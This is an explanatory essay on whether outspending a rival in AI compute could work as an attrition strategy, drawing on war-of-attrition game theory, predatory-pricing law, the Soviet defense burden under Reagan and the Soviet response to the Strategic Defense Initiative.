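# Outspending a Rival in AI Compute: Attrition as a Strategy and What It Does to AI Safety

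## What it means to compete by attrition

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. With more of it, a developer can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users at once, so companies and, increasingly, governments compete for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of American output, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and China is mobilizing to close the gap.

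In an attrition strategy, one side tries to win by making a contest last longer or cost more than its rival can bear. In AI, one side would build so much compute, perhaps with public help, that the other must either ruin itself keeping up or give up. People usually have the Cold War in mind, because in a popular story that Pacific Forum recounts, Washington planned to bankrupt the Soviet Union. Whether anyone intends to exhaust a rival is a separate question from whether heavy spending would do it. Belief in the strategy could change how carefully both sides build AI, even if nobody intends it and it would not work.

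### A race or a contest of attrition

In January 2025, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank went to the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centers, starting with $100 billion. Defense One's *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025) described it as a sign that the contest with China had begun to depend more on the quantity of computing than on clever code. People usually call that contest a race, in which the first side to finish wins. In a contest of attrition, the winner is the last side still paying, so endurance matters more than speed.

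The difference between a race and a contest of attrition matters for safety effort, meaning the money, compute, staff and time that go into making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. A company that leads a race by four months loses its lead if it spends six extra months testing a model. In a pure contest of attrition, the delay does no harm by itself, and only the added spending matters. A side with $500 billion that spends $100 billion a year can last five years. Adding $5 billion a year of safety work would shorten that by about three months. Competition in AI mixes the two kinds, and delay also costs money when customers leave or expensive chips stand idle. Still, safety work will look like a modest expense to someone who thinks of the contest as attrition, and mainly like lost time to someone who thinks of it as a race.

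### The arithmetic of holding out

The biologist John Maynard Smith developed the "war of attrition" model in 1974 to describe fights between animals, and economists later applied it to strikes, lobbying and firms in shrinking industries. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004), a set of teaching notes, gives the simplest version. Two sides want one prize of value V, and each pays c per year for as long as it stays in. When one quits, the other takes the prize, and neither gets its money back.

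The game has several equilibria, that is, pairs of strategies that neither side could improve on alone. In some, one side quits on the first day because the other is set on staying forever, and neither wastes anything. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side quits at a random time. Staying for a further short time dt costs a side c·dt. It wins V if the rival quits during that time, which happens with probability λ·dt, where λ is the rival's quitting rate. A side will quit at random only if staying and quitting are equally good for it, so the cost of staying must equal the expected gain. This gives c = λV, so each side quits at the rate c/V.

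If V is $1,000 billion and c is $100 billion a year, each side quits at a rate of 10% a year. Either side can end the contest, so it ends at a rate of 20% a year and lasts five years on average. In five years the two sides together spend $1,000 billion, the whole value of the prize. Each wins half the time, so each expects $500 billion in winnings and $500 billion in costs, and its expected payoff is zero. Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, proves that expected payoffs are zero in this kind of equilibrium even when the sides differ in strength. The length of these contests varies widely, with about 37% lasting more than five years and 14% more than ten. Because the quitting rate never changes, a contest that has already run for six years will still last another five on average.

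In this equilibrium, the side that values the prize more is more likely to lose. Suppose one side values it at $1,000 billion and the other at $2,000 billion. Each side must quit at a rate that leaves its rival indifferent between staying and quitting, which is 5% a year for the less keen side and 10% for the keener one. The keener side therefore loses two times out of three. Levin finds this strange and suggests that the less keen side would more realistically drop out at once. Adding a small chance that either side is of a kind that never quits brings the model closer to that outcome. It then has only one equilibrium, and if the sides differ only in how much they value the prize, the less keen one quits at the start with positive probability.

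Suppose instead that money is limited, and everyone knows that one side has $500 billion, enough for five years, while the other can go on for longer. Outwaiting the poorer side would cost the richer side at most $500 billion for a prize worth $1,000 billion, so the richer side will stay. The poorer side can work this out, and it would spend everything and lose if it fought, so it does best to quit on the first day. Levin makes the general point that a side certain to run out at a known date has no reason to fight until then. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006), in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, also found that publicly known budget caps matter a good deal.

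The poorer side in this example stops out of discouragement. It still has $500 billion but no longer expects to win. A side stops from exhaustion when it can no longer pay. People who talk about outspending a rival usually picture exhaustion, but a visibly richer side should win early and cheaply by discouraging its rival. A long and ruinous contest suggests that at least one side misjudged its rival or couldn't see how much money the rival had.

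A side may win a war of attrition just by looking stronger. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) models two sides that each know how much they value the prize but have only a rough idea of how much the other does. To rule out empty threats to fight forever, Myatt adds a small disturbance, such as a tiny chance that a side finds itself unable to quit. As the disturbance shrinks toward zero, the side that looks weaker quits immediately, even if it wants the prize more. The two sides fight when they look nearly equal. Each side therefore has a reason to spend money on looking determined.

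Real contests, then, continue mostly because each side is unsure how much the other values the prize. Levin also solves the case in which each side's valuation is private and neither looks stronger. Suppose each knows only that the other values the prize somewhere between nothing and $2,000 billion, with every figure equally likely, and that fighting costs $100 billion a year. By his equation, a side that values the prize at $1,000 billion would hold out for just under four years, and a side that values it at $1,800 billion for up to 28. Fighting for 28 years would cost $2,800 billion, far more than the prize is worth, but each further month is still worth paying for because the money already spent is gone whatever the side decides.

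Contests can also last longer when budgets are secret. In the model that Liu and colleagues analyze in *Resource inequality in the war of attrition*, the side with more money always keeps fighting. Because budgets are hidden, the side with less can fight too, to pass for a rich one, and it does so until it has literally exhausted its money. They give the examples of Circuit City, an electronics retailer that went bankrupt after more than ten years of price competition with Best Buy, and of British Satellite Broadcasting and Sky TV, which fought for two years and then merged.

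### The long purse and the problem of earning it back

Economists have argued longest about attrition in pricing. In the "long purse" or "deep pocket" theory, a rich firm sells below cost until a poorer rival fails, then raises its prices. *Predatory Pricing*, by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, describes a British case in which a group of shipowners on the China route offered rates they could not have sustained and sent empty ships to Hankow to underbid a newcomer.

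In 1958 the economist John McGee attacked the theory of predatory pricing using the trial record of Standard Oil, its most famous supposed example. A dominant firm loses far more than its victim on every price cut because it sells far more. With 80% of the market, it loses four dollars for each dollar lost by a rival with 20%. Investors should be glad to fund an efficient victim through the price war, and if the victim still fails, somebody can reopen its factory as soon as prices rise.

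Bolton and colleagues accept that the simple long purse story fails, apart from some regulatory uses, because it leaves out the victim's investors. They defend a more careful version, in which lenders cannot easily tell whether a young firm is losing money because a rival is attacking it or because its managers are bad. Lenders therefore protect themselves by cutting off firms with poor early results, and a predator can exploit this by making those results poor. A lender could promise to keep funding the firm regardless, but that would also protect bad managers. The strategy works best when the rival depends on outside money, that money depends on early performance, and the attacker has much better access to funds.

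An AI start-up that raises new capital every year fits that description well. A state that regards AI as vital to its security does not, because it can keep paying through bad years without persuading a lender. The modern theory therefore supports attrition between companies much better than between countries.

How often predators succeed is in dispute. According to Bolton and colleagues, the economist Roland Koller found attempted predation in seven of 23 informative court cases and success in only four, while a later study by Zerbe and Cooper found predatory pricing in 27 of 40 cases. Both samples contain only lawsuits, so they miss victims that settled, sold their business or gave in without suing.

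To win by attrition, a company must drive out its rival and then earn back what it lost, which lawyers call recoupment. The U.S. Supreme Court made recoupment part of the American legal test for predatory pricing in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993). Liggett, a small cigarette maker, had pioneered cheap generic cigarettes, and Brown & Williamson undercut it with large rebates to wholesalers. The justices accepted that a reasonable jury could find that Brown & Williamson had meant to harm competition and had sold below cost for 18 months. But Liggett lost because the court saw no reasonable prospect that Brown & Williamson could recover its losses. The company had never held more than 12% of the cigarette market, so it would have needed its competitors to tacitly keep prices high along with it. Plaintiffs have found the test so hard to meet that predatory pricing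 claims have fallen into disuse, according to Hemphill and Weiser's *Bringing Reality to the Law of Predatory Pricing*.

The court counted the time value of money among the losses, which is a large amount in a contest over compute. A side that spends $100 billion a year for five years, with money costing 10% a year, is down about $611 billion by the end. To recover this, it needs about $61 billion a year in extra profit, indefinitely, beyond what it would have made with the rival still in business. Any newcomer that undercuts its prices reduces that profit. A government might count military advantage as part of the return, which makes the test easier to pass but much harder to check.

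Data centers keep some of their value, but the analysis so far treats the money spent on them as lost. In *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, Betto and Thomas (2023) describe a "war of investment", which they suggest as a model for Cold War military spending and competition between technology companies. Each side buys capital that wears out over time. The winner takes the monopoly profits and keeps whatever capital it has left over, so its prize grows with its lead. In one of their worked examples, a contest between two equal sides can last up to six years and lasts two on average. If one side is twice as strong, the average drops to one year because the weaker side stays out half of the time. The loser in their model recovers nothing, but an AI company that drops out still owns data centers and can rent them out. Because both sides keep useful capital, heavy spending is easier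 to bear than the basic war of attrition implies.

### Four conditions for exhaustion

For one side's spending to exhaust another, four conditions have to hold together.

1. The rival must respond in kind. In the basic model a side either pays or quits. A real rival can let the other build, keep its own spending where it was and stay in the contest, and then it bears no extra cost at all.
2. The burden must be heavy for the rival. Burden here means spending on the contest as a share of a country's total output, so the same $100 billion weighs ten times as much on an economy one-tenth the size.
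3. The rival must lack a cheaper answer. If it can offset $100 billion of the other side's building with $10 billion of something different, the spender exhausts itself first.
4. The spender must last longer, which depends on the patience of its investors and voters as well as on its wealth.

Discouragement asks for less. A rival can give up while its burden is still light, provided it believes that the fourth condition holds.

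### Who has applied the idea to compute

Commenting on Stargate, the venture capital firm Lux Capital wrote that the winner of the AI race is whoever ends up with the most chips and "can bankrupt everyone else at the table". The remark follows a line from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about simply needing more compute. Lux did not name a country, and the competitors include American companies.

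Chronicles' *The Computing Arms Race of Cold War 2.0* argues that Ronald Reagan's arms race pushed the Soviet Union to the edge of bankruptcy and that spending on AI and computing could dwarf that arms race. It does not say that Washington plans to do the same to China, and it ends by hoping that both sides show restraint.

Sen and Pradhan (2025), in *Star Wars Syndrome*, compare Stargate with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the space-based missile shield that Reagan proposed in 1983, nicknamed Star Wars. They argue that the missile shield undermined decades of arms control, and that Stargate is a similar self-defeating reflex that will entrench the rivalry and make an American-led agreement on AI less likely. This is nearly the opposite of what the popular story of Star Wars would suggest, which is that Stargate will bankrupt Beijing. They also report Elon Musk's opinion that Stargate's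 main investors did not have the money. Doubts like this about a competitor's funds keep a contest going.

Leaders' stated aim is to be ahead. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman and President Trump presented Stargate as a way to secure American leadership over China. The Economist's *Investment plan says a lot about Donald Trump’s AI priorities* lists more practical motives: Trump wanted investment, a booming stock market and a claim to be beating China, and the companies wanted bigger models and enough customers to justify them. Sen and Pradhan cite China's 2017 national AI plan, whose declared goal is world leadership by 2030.

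The few explicit statements come from an investor and some commentators, none of whom speaks for a government, so we can't tell from them whether planners in Washington or Beijing have considered exhausting the other side. The public announcements don't help much either, because although a strategy of discouragement works only if the rival hears about the $500 billion, a company looking for investors also has good reason to advertise that figure.

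## American rearmament and the Soviet defense burden

The American government has declassified many of its plans from the 1980s, so historians can check the popular story that trying to match American military spending bankrupted the Soviet Union. They can't yet do the same for any secret plans Washington or Beijing may have for the contest over compute. When Ronald Reagan died in June 2004, the American Forces Press Service wrote that Soviet military spending "in an attempt to keep up with the Americans eventually broke their bank". The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis quoted the line in Arms Control Wonk's *Lies, damn lies and statistics* (2004) and called the idea a ridiculous and persistent myth. The spending figures mostly support Lewis, but the case for the popular story is stronger than the word "myth" suggests.

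### What Reagan ordered

Reagan set out his aims in two secret directives. In the first, the White House's *U.S. National Security Strategy* (1982), or NSDD 32, he proposed to loosen Moscow's hold on its allies by making the Soviet Union "bear the brunt of its economic shortcomings". The second was the White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983), or NSDD 75, which the historian Richard Pipes drafted, according to the State Department. In it, Reagan told officials to avoid subsidizing the Soviet economy or making Moscow's choices about resources easier, because this would relieve the pressure for structural change. In Afghanistan, they were to keep the burden on the Soviets heavy for as long as the occupation lasted. He also called for steady, long-term growth in American defense spending as the most important way to show Moscow America's "resolve and political staying-power", which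 a side in a war of attrition would also want to show its rival.

Neither directive contains an instruction to make Moscow spend more on weapons. In NSDD 32, Reagan sought "restraint in Soviet military spending", the opposite of what a leader trying to exhaust a rival would want, and he expected the Soviet military to keep expanding despite the pressure on the Soviet economy. In NSDD 75, he described American resources as finite, made negotiation the third element of his policy and warned that a rapid breakthrough was unlikely.

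In public, the administration justified its build-up as catching up. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on a January 1981 hearing, the new defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told senators that his predecessor, Harold Brown, had put it well: "When we build they build. When we stop they build." A year later the Department of Defense was still telling Congress that America had not yet matched the Soviet effort. If Brown was right, Soviet spending did not depend on American spending, and the United States could not have exhausted Moscow by provoking it to build.

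In American Heritage's *Reagan Outfoxes the Soviet Union* (2026), Weinberger recalls a more aggressive, comprehensive strategy that "included economic warfare", a phrase he also used in top-secret Pentagon documents. By this account, a few officials hoped to strain the Soviet economy by shifting the competition to advanced technology, where America was strong. They also cut off Soviet access to Western technology, armed the Afghan resistance, funded the Solidarity movement in Poland and worked with Saudi Arabia to push down the price of oil, which the Soviet Union sold for hard currency. So some of Reagan's advisers did intend to worsen the Soviet economic crisis, and outspending Moscow was one of several means.

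### Making the other side pay more

The Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall had a cheaper idea, which strategists call cost imposition. As an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, he studied long-term trends in Soviet military spending with Joseph Loftus. According to Balzer (2024), the two concluded that the German invasion had left Soviet leaders inclined to spend heavily on defending their territory against air attack. The Soviet Union had a separate air defense service with a preeminent position in the military. A 1972 RAND report, which has circulated in German as *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets*, urged the United States to accept that it was in a long arms race, work out what the contest was about and set its own goals.

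An American planner could use a habit like this. Suppose that $10 billion of new bombers leads Moscow to spend $30 billion on radars, interceptors and missiles. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) reports that in 1984 the CIA put Soviet output at 55% of American output. At that ratio, the Soviet Union would spend a share of its output more than five times as large as the American share. Moscow also could not spend that money on missiles aimed at the United States. The method depends on knowing which threats the rival will overreact to, and it fails if the rival learns to ignore them.

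### Soviet witnesses and Soviet decline

Several former Soviet officials have said the pressure worked. American Heritage quotes Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, as calling American policy in the 1980s "a catalyst" for the Soviet collapse, and Yevgenny Novikov, a former senior staff member of the Communist Party's Central Committee, as calling it "a major factor". Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, a former foreign minister, said programs such as the Strategic Defense Initiative sped up Soviet decline. General Makhmut Gareev recalled an American build-up "at a pace and in forms never noted before".

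These men were well placed to judge the mood in Moscow, but Kalugin and Novikov were speaking about American policy as a whole, including Afghanistan and trade restrictions. In these remarks, none of the four estimates the cost of the arms race or names anything the state could no longer afford.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) make a stronger argument from economic data in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and the slowdown worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Before the First World War, a gap of only 0.8 points between Britain and Germany was enough to make British leaders rethink their foreign policy.

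Brooks and Wohlforth think that the Soviet Union was even more sensitive to decline than Britain had been. It had a single main rival, so any loss of ground was plainly that rival's gain, and most of the world's largest economies sided with the rival. It was also a challenger that had never come close to catching up. By the CIA's estimate, which many economists consider too generous, its output peaked at 57% of America's in 1970. A challenger can hope to win while it is gaining, but a Soviet leader in 1985 had good reason to doubt that his country's position would improve with time.

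Their argument explains why the Soviet Union might have given up, but American rearmament is only a small part of that explanation. Trachtenberg shows that by 1966, 15 years before Reagan took office, the CIA's leading expert on the Soviet economy was already calling its slowdown "a well-known story".

### An arms race that breaks a budget

The economist Murray Wolfson proposed a model in which an arms race could cause a collapse. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison 2003) applies it to the Soviet Union. In the model, the government needs the country's output to provide at least enough investment to replace worn-out capital, enough consumption to keep people loyal and working, and enough military force to deter an attack. American military spending determines how much military force is enough, so when the United States builds up its forces, the Soviet Union has to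 match the buildup.

If the investment, consumption and military spending a country needs add up to more than it produces, it has to cut one of them. Cutting investment shrinks the capital stock, which lowers output and leaves even less to invest. Cutting consumption loses the population's cooperation, and cutting the military leaves the country open to attack.

Suppose that output is 100 and that consumption and investment together need 80, with both figures growing 1% a year. Military needs start at 15 and grow 4% a year because the United States is building up. At first the country has 5 to spare. The budget fails after t years, when

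80 × 1.01^t + 15 × 1.04^t > 100 × 1.01^t.

Subtracting civilian needs from both sides and dividing by 1.01^t gives 15 × (1.04/1.01)^t > 20, which is true once t reaches about 9.8. After ten years, output is 110.5, but civilian needs of 88.4 and military needs of 22.2 add up to 110.6. Military needs have risen from 15% of output to 20%.

How soon the budget fails depends on how much faster military needs grow than output. If military needs grew 8% a year instead of 4%, the budget would fail in a little over four years. If they still grew 4% but output and civilian needs grew 3% a year instead of 1%, it would fail in about 30 years. A slowdown in the Soviet economy could therefore bring on the crisis without any change in American policy, which makes it hard to tell afterward whether the slowdown or American policy caused it.

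### How heavy the burden was

Estimates of the Soviet defense burden in 1980 range from under 3% to about 25% of output. Harrison collected most of the figures below and calculated the last one from a document of doubtful authenticity.

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of Soviet GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 48.7 | 7.9% |
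| Official budget as revised in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, economist | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| William Lee, former CIA employee | 93 to 106 | 15.0 to 17.1% |
| U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency | 96 to 107 | 15.5 to 17.3% |
| Konoplev report, adjusted by Harrison | 138.1 | 22.3 to 24.6% |

Harrison calls the lowest figure "a transparent lie". Two former Soviet officials, Iurii Masliukov and Evgenii Glubokov, later explained that accountants had hidden weapons purchases and military research by moving them into the budget for the civilian economy. The revised 1989 budget put them back, but many specialists suspected that it still omitted some spending.

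The CIA estimated Soviet defense spending by counting the weapons, soldiers and supplies its analysts could detect, working out what each would cost and adding up the results, rather than using the official Soviet budget. Critics such as Lee thought the analysts missed some items and underestimated how quickly Soviet weapons were improving. In the 1970s a figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970 reached the West, more than double the CIA's estimate for that year. The agency raised its estimate but insisted that it would have done so anyway.

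Prices cause further disagreement. The Soviet state subsidized its arms factories, so the military got more for a ruble than civilian buyers did. Harrison calculates from Steinberg's figures for 1988 that one ruble of the weapons budget bought what would have cost 2.3 rubles without subsidies. Adding up the prices the military paid therefore understates what the weapons cost the country.

The last row of the table comes from 13 photocopied pages that someone sent, unasked, to the British economist Peter Wiles in 1991 or 1992. They appear to be a secret report by Boris Konoplev, the party chief of the Perm region, on defense spending from 1976 to 1980. The document is dated January 7, 1981, although Harrison dates it to 1982 in his summary. If the report is genuine, the Soviet Union was spending more than a fifth of its output on defense in peacetime, compared with Germany's 23% in 1939.

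There are several reasons to doubt the report. Nobody knows where it was before it reached Wiles, and no other source mentions the commission that Konoplev supposedly chaired. Some of the totals do not add up. Spending rises by exactly 6.36 billion rubles three years in a row, and maintenance takes exactly 40% of the five-year total and weapons exactly 25%, a pattern no real budget would show. Specialists had expected any hidden spending to be on weapons, but nearly all the extra money is in maintenance, construction and foreign commitments. Harrison's best guess is that the defense ministry gave Konoplev's staff only rough percentages and left them to work out the ruble amounts. He gave the document 21 points out of 40 on four tests of authenticity, about what he would expect from tossing a coin.

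The American defense burden was over 10% in the 1950s and often above 6% in the 1980s, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Grand Strategy* (2015), and the American economy grew well for most of that time. A Soviet burden of 8% would have been close to America's, while one of 15% would have been more than twice as heavy and would have fallen on a poorer population. Most Western estimates that tried to include hidden costs fall between 13% and 17%, so the Soviet burden was probably heavy, which is one of the four conditions for exhaustion.

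### Whether Moscow tried to keep up

Attrition also requires the rival to respond in kind, and here the evidence is much less favorable. Arms Control Wonk quotes the historian Frances FitzGerald's summary of the CIA's later findings. Soviet military spending grew only 1.3% a year for a decade from 1975, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. It then grew 4.3% a year from 1985 through 1987 because of earlier decisions. The American military budget meanwhile grew an average of 8% a year.

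The Soviet economy grew about 2% a year between 1975 and 1985, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev’s Economy*. If the defense burden was 15% in 1975, it would have fallen to 14% by 1985. Even if the economy had not grown at all, the burden would have risen only to about 17%. The faster military growth of 1985 to 1987 would have added roughly one percentage point, assuming that output still grew 2% a year. Wolfson's model requires military needs to outgrow the economy by a wide margin for many years, which these figures do not show.

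Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to spend. *The Burden of Soviet Defense* (Becker 1981) pointed out that their military budget had grown for two decades while the economy slowed. Becker doubted that foreign threats explained much of this growth. He thought it reflected the leadership's priorities and a decision-making system that protected them.

Defenders of the exhaustion story can reply that Soviet spending might have fallen in the early 1980s without Reagan's build-up, so American rearmament could have raised the burden without a visible jump in the figures. Becker himself expected the build-up to add to the pressure on Moscow to keep up its pace. The "earlier decisions" behind the growth of 1985 to 1987 could also have been a delayed response to Reagan. Neither possibility is far-fetched, but the first depends on a guess about what Moscow would otherwise have done, and the second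 explains only a few years of moderate growth.

Knopf (2004), in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?*, agrees that Moscow never matched the build-up and thinks it mattered mainly for its effect on what Soviet leaders believed. In the 1970s they had been convinced that the "correlation of forces", their term for the overall trend in military, economic and political strength, favored socialism. America's recovery under Reagan showed them they were wrong and made it easier for new ideas to get a hearing. This effect is closer to discouragement than to exhaustion, because it could have happened even if the build-up had cost the Soviet treasury nothing.

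Frightening a rival can also be dangerous. Knopf describes how the KGB came to believe that Reagan might be planning a surprise nuclear attack, and how in the fall of 1983 it concluded that American forces might be in the last stages of preparing one. The United States was not certain to outlast the Soviet Union, either. From 1983 until Reagan left office, more Americans wanted to cut defense spending than to raise it, which gave Soviet leaders who read American opinion polls some reason to wait.

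### How much defense slowed the economy

A defense burden can do harm without growing if it diverts investment from the rest of the economy for long enough. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1995) compared Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 with that of other countries. They found that the Soviet Union had the worst record in the world after allowing for its high investment and educated workforce. They also found some evidence that defense spending "modestly contributed" to this poor growth, though they had called that evidence tentative in a working paper the year before.

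They mainly blame falling returns to capital. The Soviet Union kept adding machines and buildings but could not easily substitute them for workers, so each addition produced less than the one before. Other countries, such as Japan and South Korea, had relied just as heavily on accumulating capital but avoided this problem because they could more easily replace labor with machines.

Standard growth theory also suggests a modest effect. Harrison explains that if a government pays for its army by holding down consumption, people are poorer but the economy can grow as fast as before. If it cuts investment instead, growth slows for a time and then recovers, because scarcer capital makes each new machine worth more. Harrison adds that this may not have been true of the Soviet Union. Where machines cannot easily replace workers, the economy may need to invest a larger share of its output every year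 just to keep growing, so even a constant defense share becomes a heavier burden over time. Easterly and Fischer's main finding therefore implies that defense spending could have done more damage than they estimate, though nobody has measured how much more. Harrison concludes that the burden mattered but that "we do not know exactly why."

### Gorbachev cuts first

Harrison has two objections to Wolfson's model as an account of the Soviet collapse. One is that minimum requirements are rarely sharp. Between 1941 and 1944, Germany tripled its war production and built factories faster than Allied bombs destroyed them, even as civilians went short. Governments and populations under strain find substitutes for things they had thought essential. In the worked example above, a country that reduced its civilian needs from 80 to 78 would last about three more years.

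The other objection to the claim that the arms race broke the Soviet budget is that the economy began to collapse in 1990, after Gorbachev had decided that the country needed less military force to deter an attack and could leave more for investment and consumption. If the arms race had been the cause, the economy should have given way while the government was still trying to keep up.

But the cuts came late, and the sources disagree about when they began. FitzGerald says Gorbachev reduced the budget from 1988. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reports that American intelligence found military spending rose 3% after inflation that year, and Masliukov and Glubokov put the peak in 1988–89. Gorbachev did not announce a cut of 500,000 troops at the United Nations until December 1988, as the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *National Security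 Directive 23* recounts, and his plan to reduce military spending by 14.2% followed. The savings could hardly have rescued the economy in the short time before 1990. This weakens Harrison's point about timing, although Moscow did give up the race before its economy collapsed.

Brooks and Wohlforth's argument suggests a more direct reply, that the burden itself pushed Gorbachev to cut military spending. In Wolfson's model, one of the three requirements must give way, and in the Soviet case the military one did. In December 1984, a few months before he took power, Gorbachev said that only an "intensive acceleration" of the economy would let the country enter the new millennium as a great power. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that many of the new ideas that other scholars credit with ending the Cold War were largely a product of this economic pressure. They pay particular attention to hard-line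 officials, who felt the same pressure but had little sympathy for the new ideas.

The reply is convincing as an explanation of why Moscow retreated. Harrison himself describes Gorbachev as keenly aware of the military burden. The reply is less convincing as evidence that the United States caused the retreat by outspending him, since most of the burden predated Reagan's build-up and the economic slowdown that made it harder to bear began earlier still. If Soviet officials are right that spending peaked in 1988–89, the country had not run out of money for weapons either. Gorbachev could also lower his estimate of how much force was enough because he kept his nuclear weapons. Brooks and Wohlforth note that these gave the country a margin of safety, which made retreat easier for many in Moscow to accept.

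## The Soviet answer to the Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan proposed a missile shield on March 23, 1983, saying he wanted to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". That would have removed the margin of safety they gave Moscow. The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors, some of them based in orbit, that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Gerold Yonas, who became SDI's first chief scientist, recalls in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he helped prepare the program's five-year, $25 billion research plan.

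SDI is the usual model for beating a rival with a technology it cannot afford, because it depended on computers, sensors and optics, in which the United States was well ahead. *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War* (Lazzari, 2008) quotes a 1991 newspaper article in which Reagan argued that SDI would force Soviet leaders to admit they could not pay for both a huge offensive arsenal and a defensive one. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thought that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge".

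There is little evidence that anyone planned it that way. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, reportedly called SDI the greatest sting operation in history, but Yonas answered that "there was no sting, there was no plan". Reagan gave nearly the opposite reason in the January 1984 directive that set up the program. *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI* reports that Reagan argued the United States needed defensive options of its own in case the Soviet Union built a missile defense first. Hoffman, who wrote the paper, considers that fear exaggerated, but Washington still saw SDI partly as a way to match the Soviets.

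### Matching the shield

Soviet leaders denounced the plan immediately, since even an imperfect shield could help an attacker. If the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads and an American shield stopped 90% of those fired, an all-out attack would still land 1,000. But if an American first strike had already destroyed 90% of the Soviet force, Moscow could fire only 1,000 and land 100.

For almost two years, though, Soviet leaders did little about SDI. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig reconstructs their response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a missile engineer who worked on the defense industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons production, planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none of them about SDI. Soviet leaders were far more worried about the Pershing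 II, a fast nuclear missile that the United States was about to deploy in Western Europe.

Soviet interest in SDI grew in 1985, after Reagan praised the shield in his second inaugural address and the KGB made intelligence on it a top priority. Hoffman, who also used Kataev's papers, reports that Kataev's office received about ten cables a day on military and technical matters, 30 to 40% of them about SDI and missile defense. Many were just press clippings. Kataev thought that agents and analysts overestimated the threat because they were afraid of being caught underestimating it.

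Soviet scientists were calmer. Soon after Reagan's speech, the Military-Industrial Commission asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess lasers and other beam weapons. The group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had reason to agree, because they had spent much of the 1970s on a missile defense laser, Terra-3, and abandoned it in 1978 when it did not work well enough.

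This advice gave the government grounds to wait, but the ministries that built Soviet weapons saw SDI as a chance to get money for their own projects. Internal reports that doubted SDI also recommended further research, which may have helped the ministries' case. M. I. Gerasev, a Soviet specialist on the United States whom Yonas quotes, said the enthusiasts "came running with comprehensive projects expecting to be showered with funds".

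On July 15, 1985, four months after Gorbachev took power, the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs. D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based defenses, including Moscow's missile defense system and interceptors to guard missile silos. SK-1000, under the Ministry of General Machine Building, covered space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The leadership wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a full missile defense, but did not commit to deploying one.

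Hoffman reports that cost estimates for the package ran into the tens of billions of rubles. At 30 billion rubles over five years, for example, it would have cost 6 billion a year. That is about 6% of the CIA's estimate of Soviet defense spending in 1980 and 1% of Soviet output, which is a lot for a research program but not enough to bankrupt a country.

Much of the spending on the Soviet response wasn't new either. Podvig found that the most expensive projects were already years old and that most of the others never got beyond paper research. The ministry had put almost every Soviet space project into SK-1000, including the Mir space station and the Soviet space shuttle, probably to make their funding more secure. He concludes that neither SDI nor the Soviet response added substantially to the military burden. Because Soviet cost figures are unreliable, he judges the effort mainly by the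 hardware that engineers built and tested.

By contrast, Yonas quotes Makhmut Gareev, the general who recalled the pace of the American build-up, as saying that the Soviet Union spent "tens of times more" than the United States on this kind of research. The quote includes no figures, and the work it describes was already under way in the 1970s, so SDI can't have caused all of that spending.

### A cheaper answer

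The most visible part of the matching effort was Skif-DM, an early test version of a laser battle station. After the July 1985 decision, officials wanted it in orbit as early as 1986, even though it would be little more than a mockup. By early 1987 Gorbachev was trying to negotiate a ban on weapons in space, and a Soviet weapon in orbit would have been embarrassing. Officials canceled most of Skif-DM's experiments in February, and the Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. The rocket worked when it launched on May 15, 1987, but a guidance fault sent the spacecraft into the Pacific. By September all work on its successor had stopped.

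By then Soviet engineers had a different plan. In October 1986, two days after Gorbachev's summit with Reagan at Reykjavik in Iceland, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American shield. The answer came back in July 1987 as two programs. The first, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), was a set of improvements to Soviet missiles:

- engines that burned out sooner, which would give the defense less time to hit a rising missile
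- heat-absorbing coatings and spinning missile bodies, which would make lasers less effective
- decoys and gliding warheads, which would be harder to track
- missiles with five to ten separate second stages, which would turn one target into many early in the flight

The second, Kontseptsiya-R, was mainly a plan to attack the satellites that an American shield would depend on. The Soviets estimated that it would cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000.

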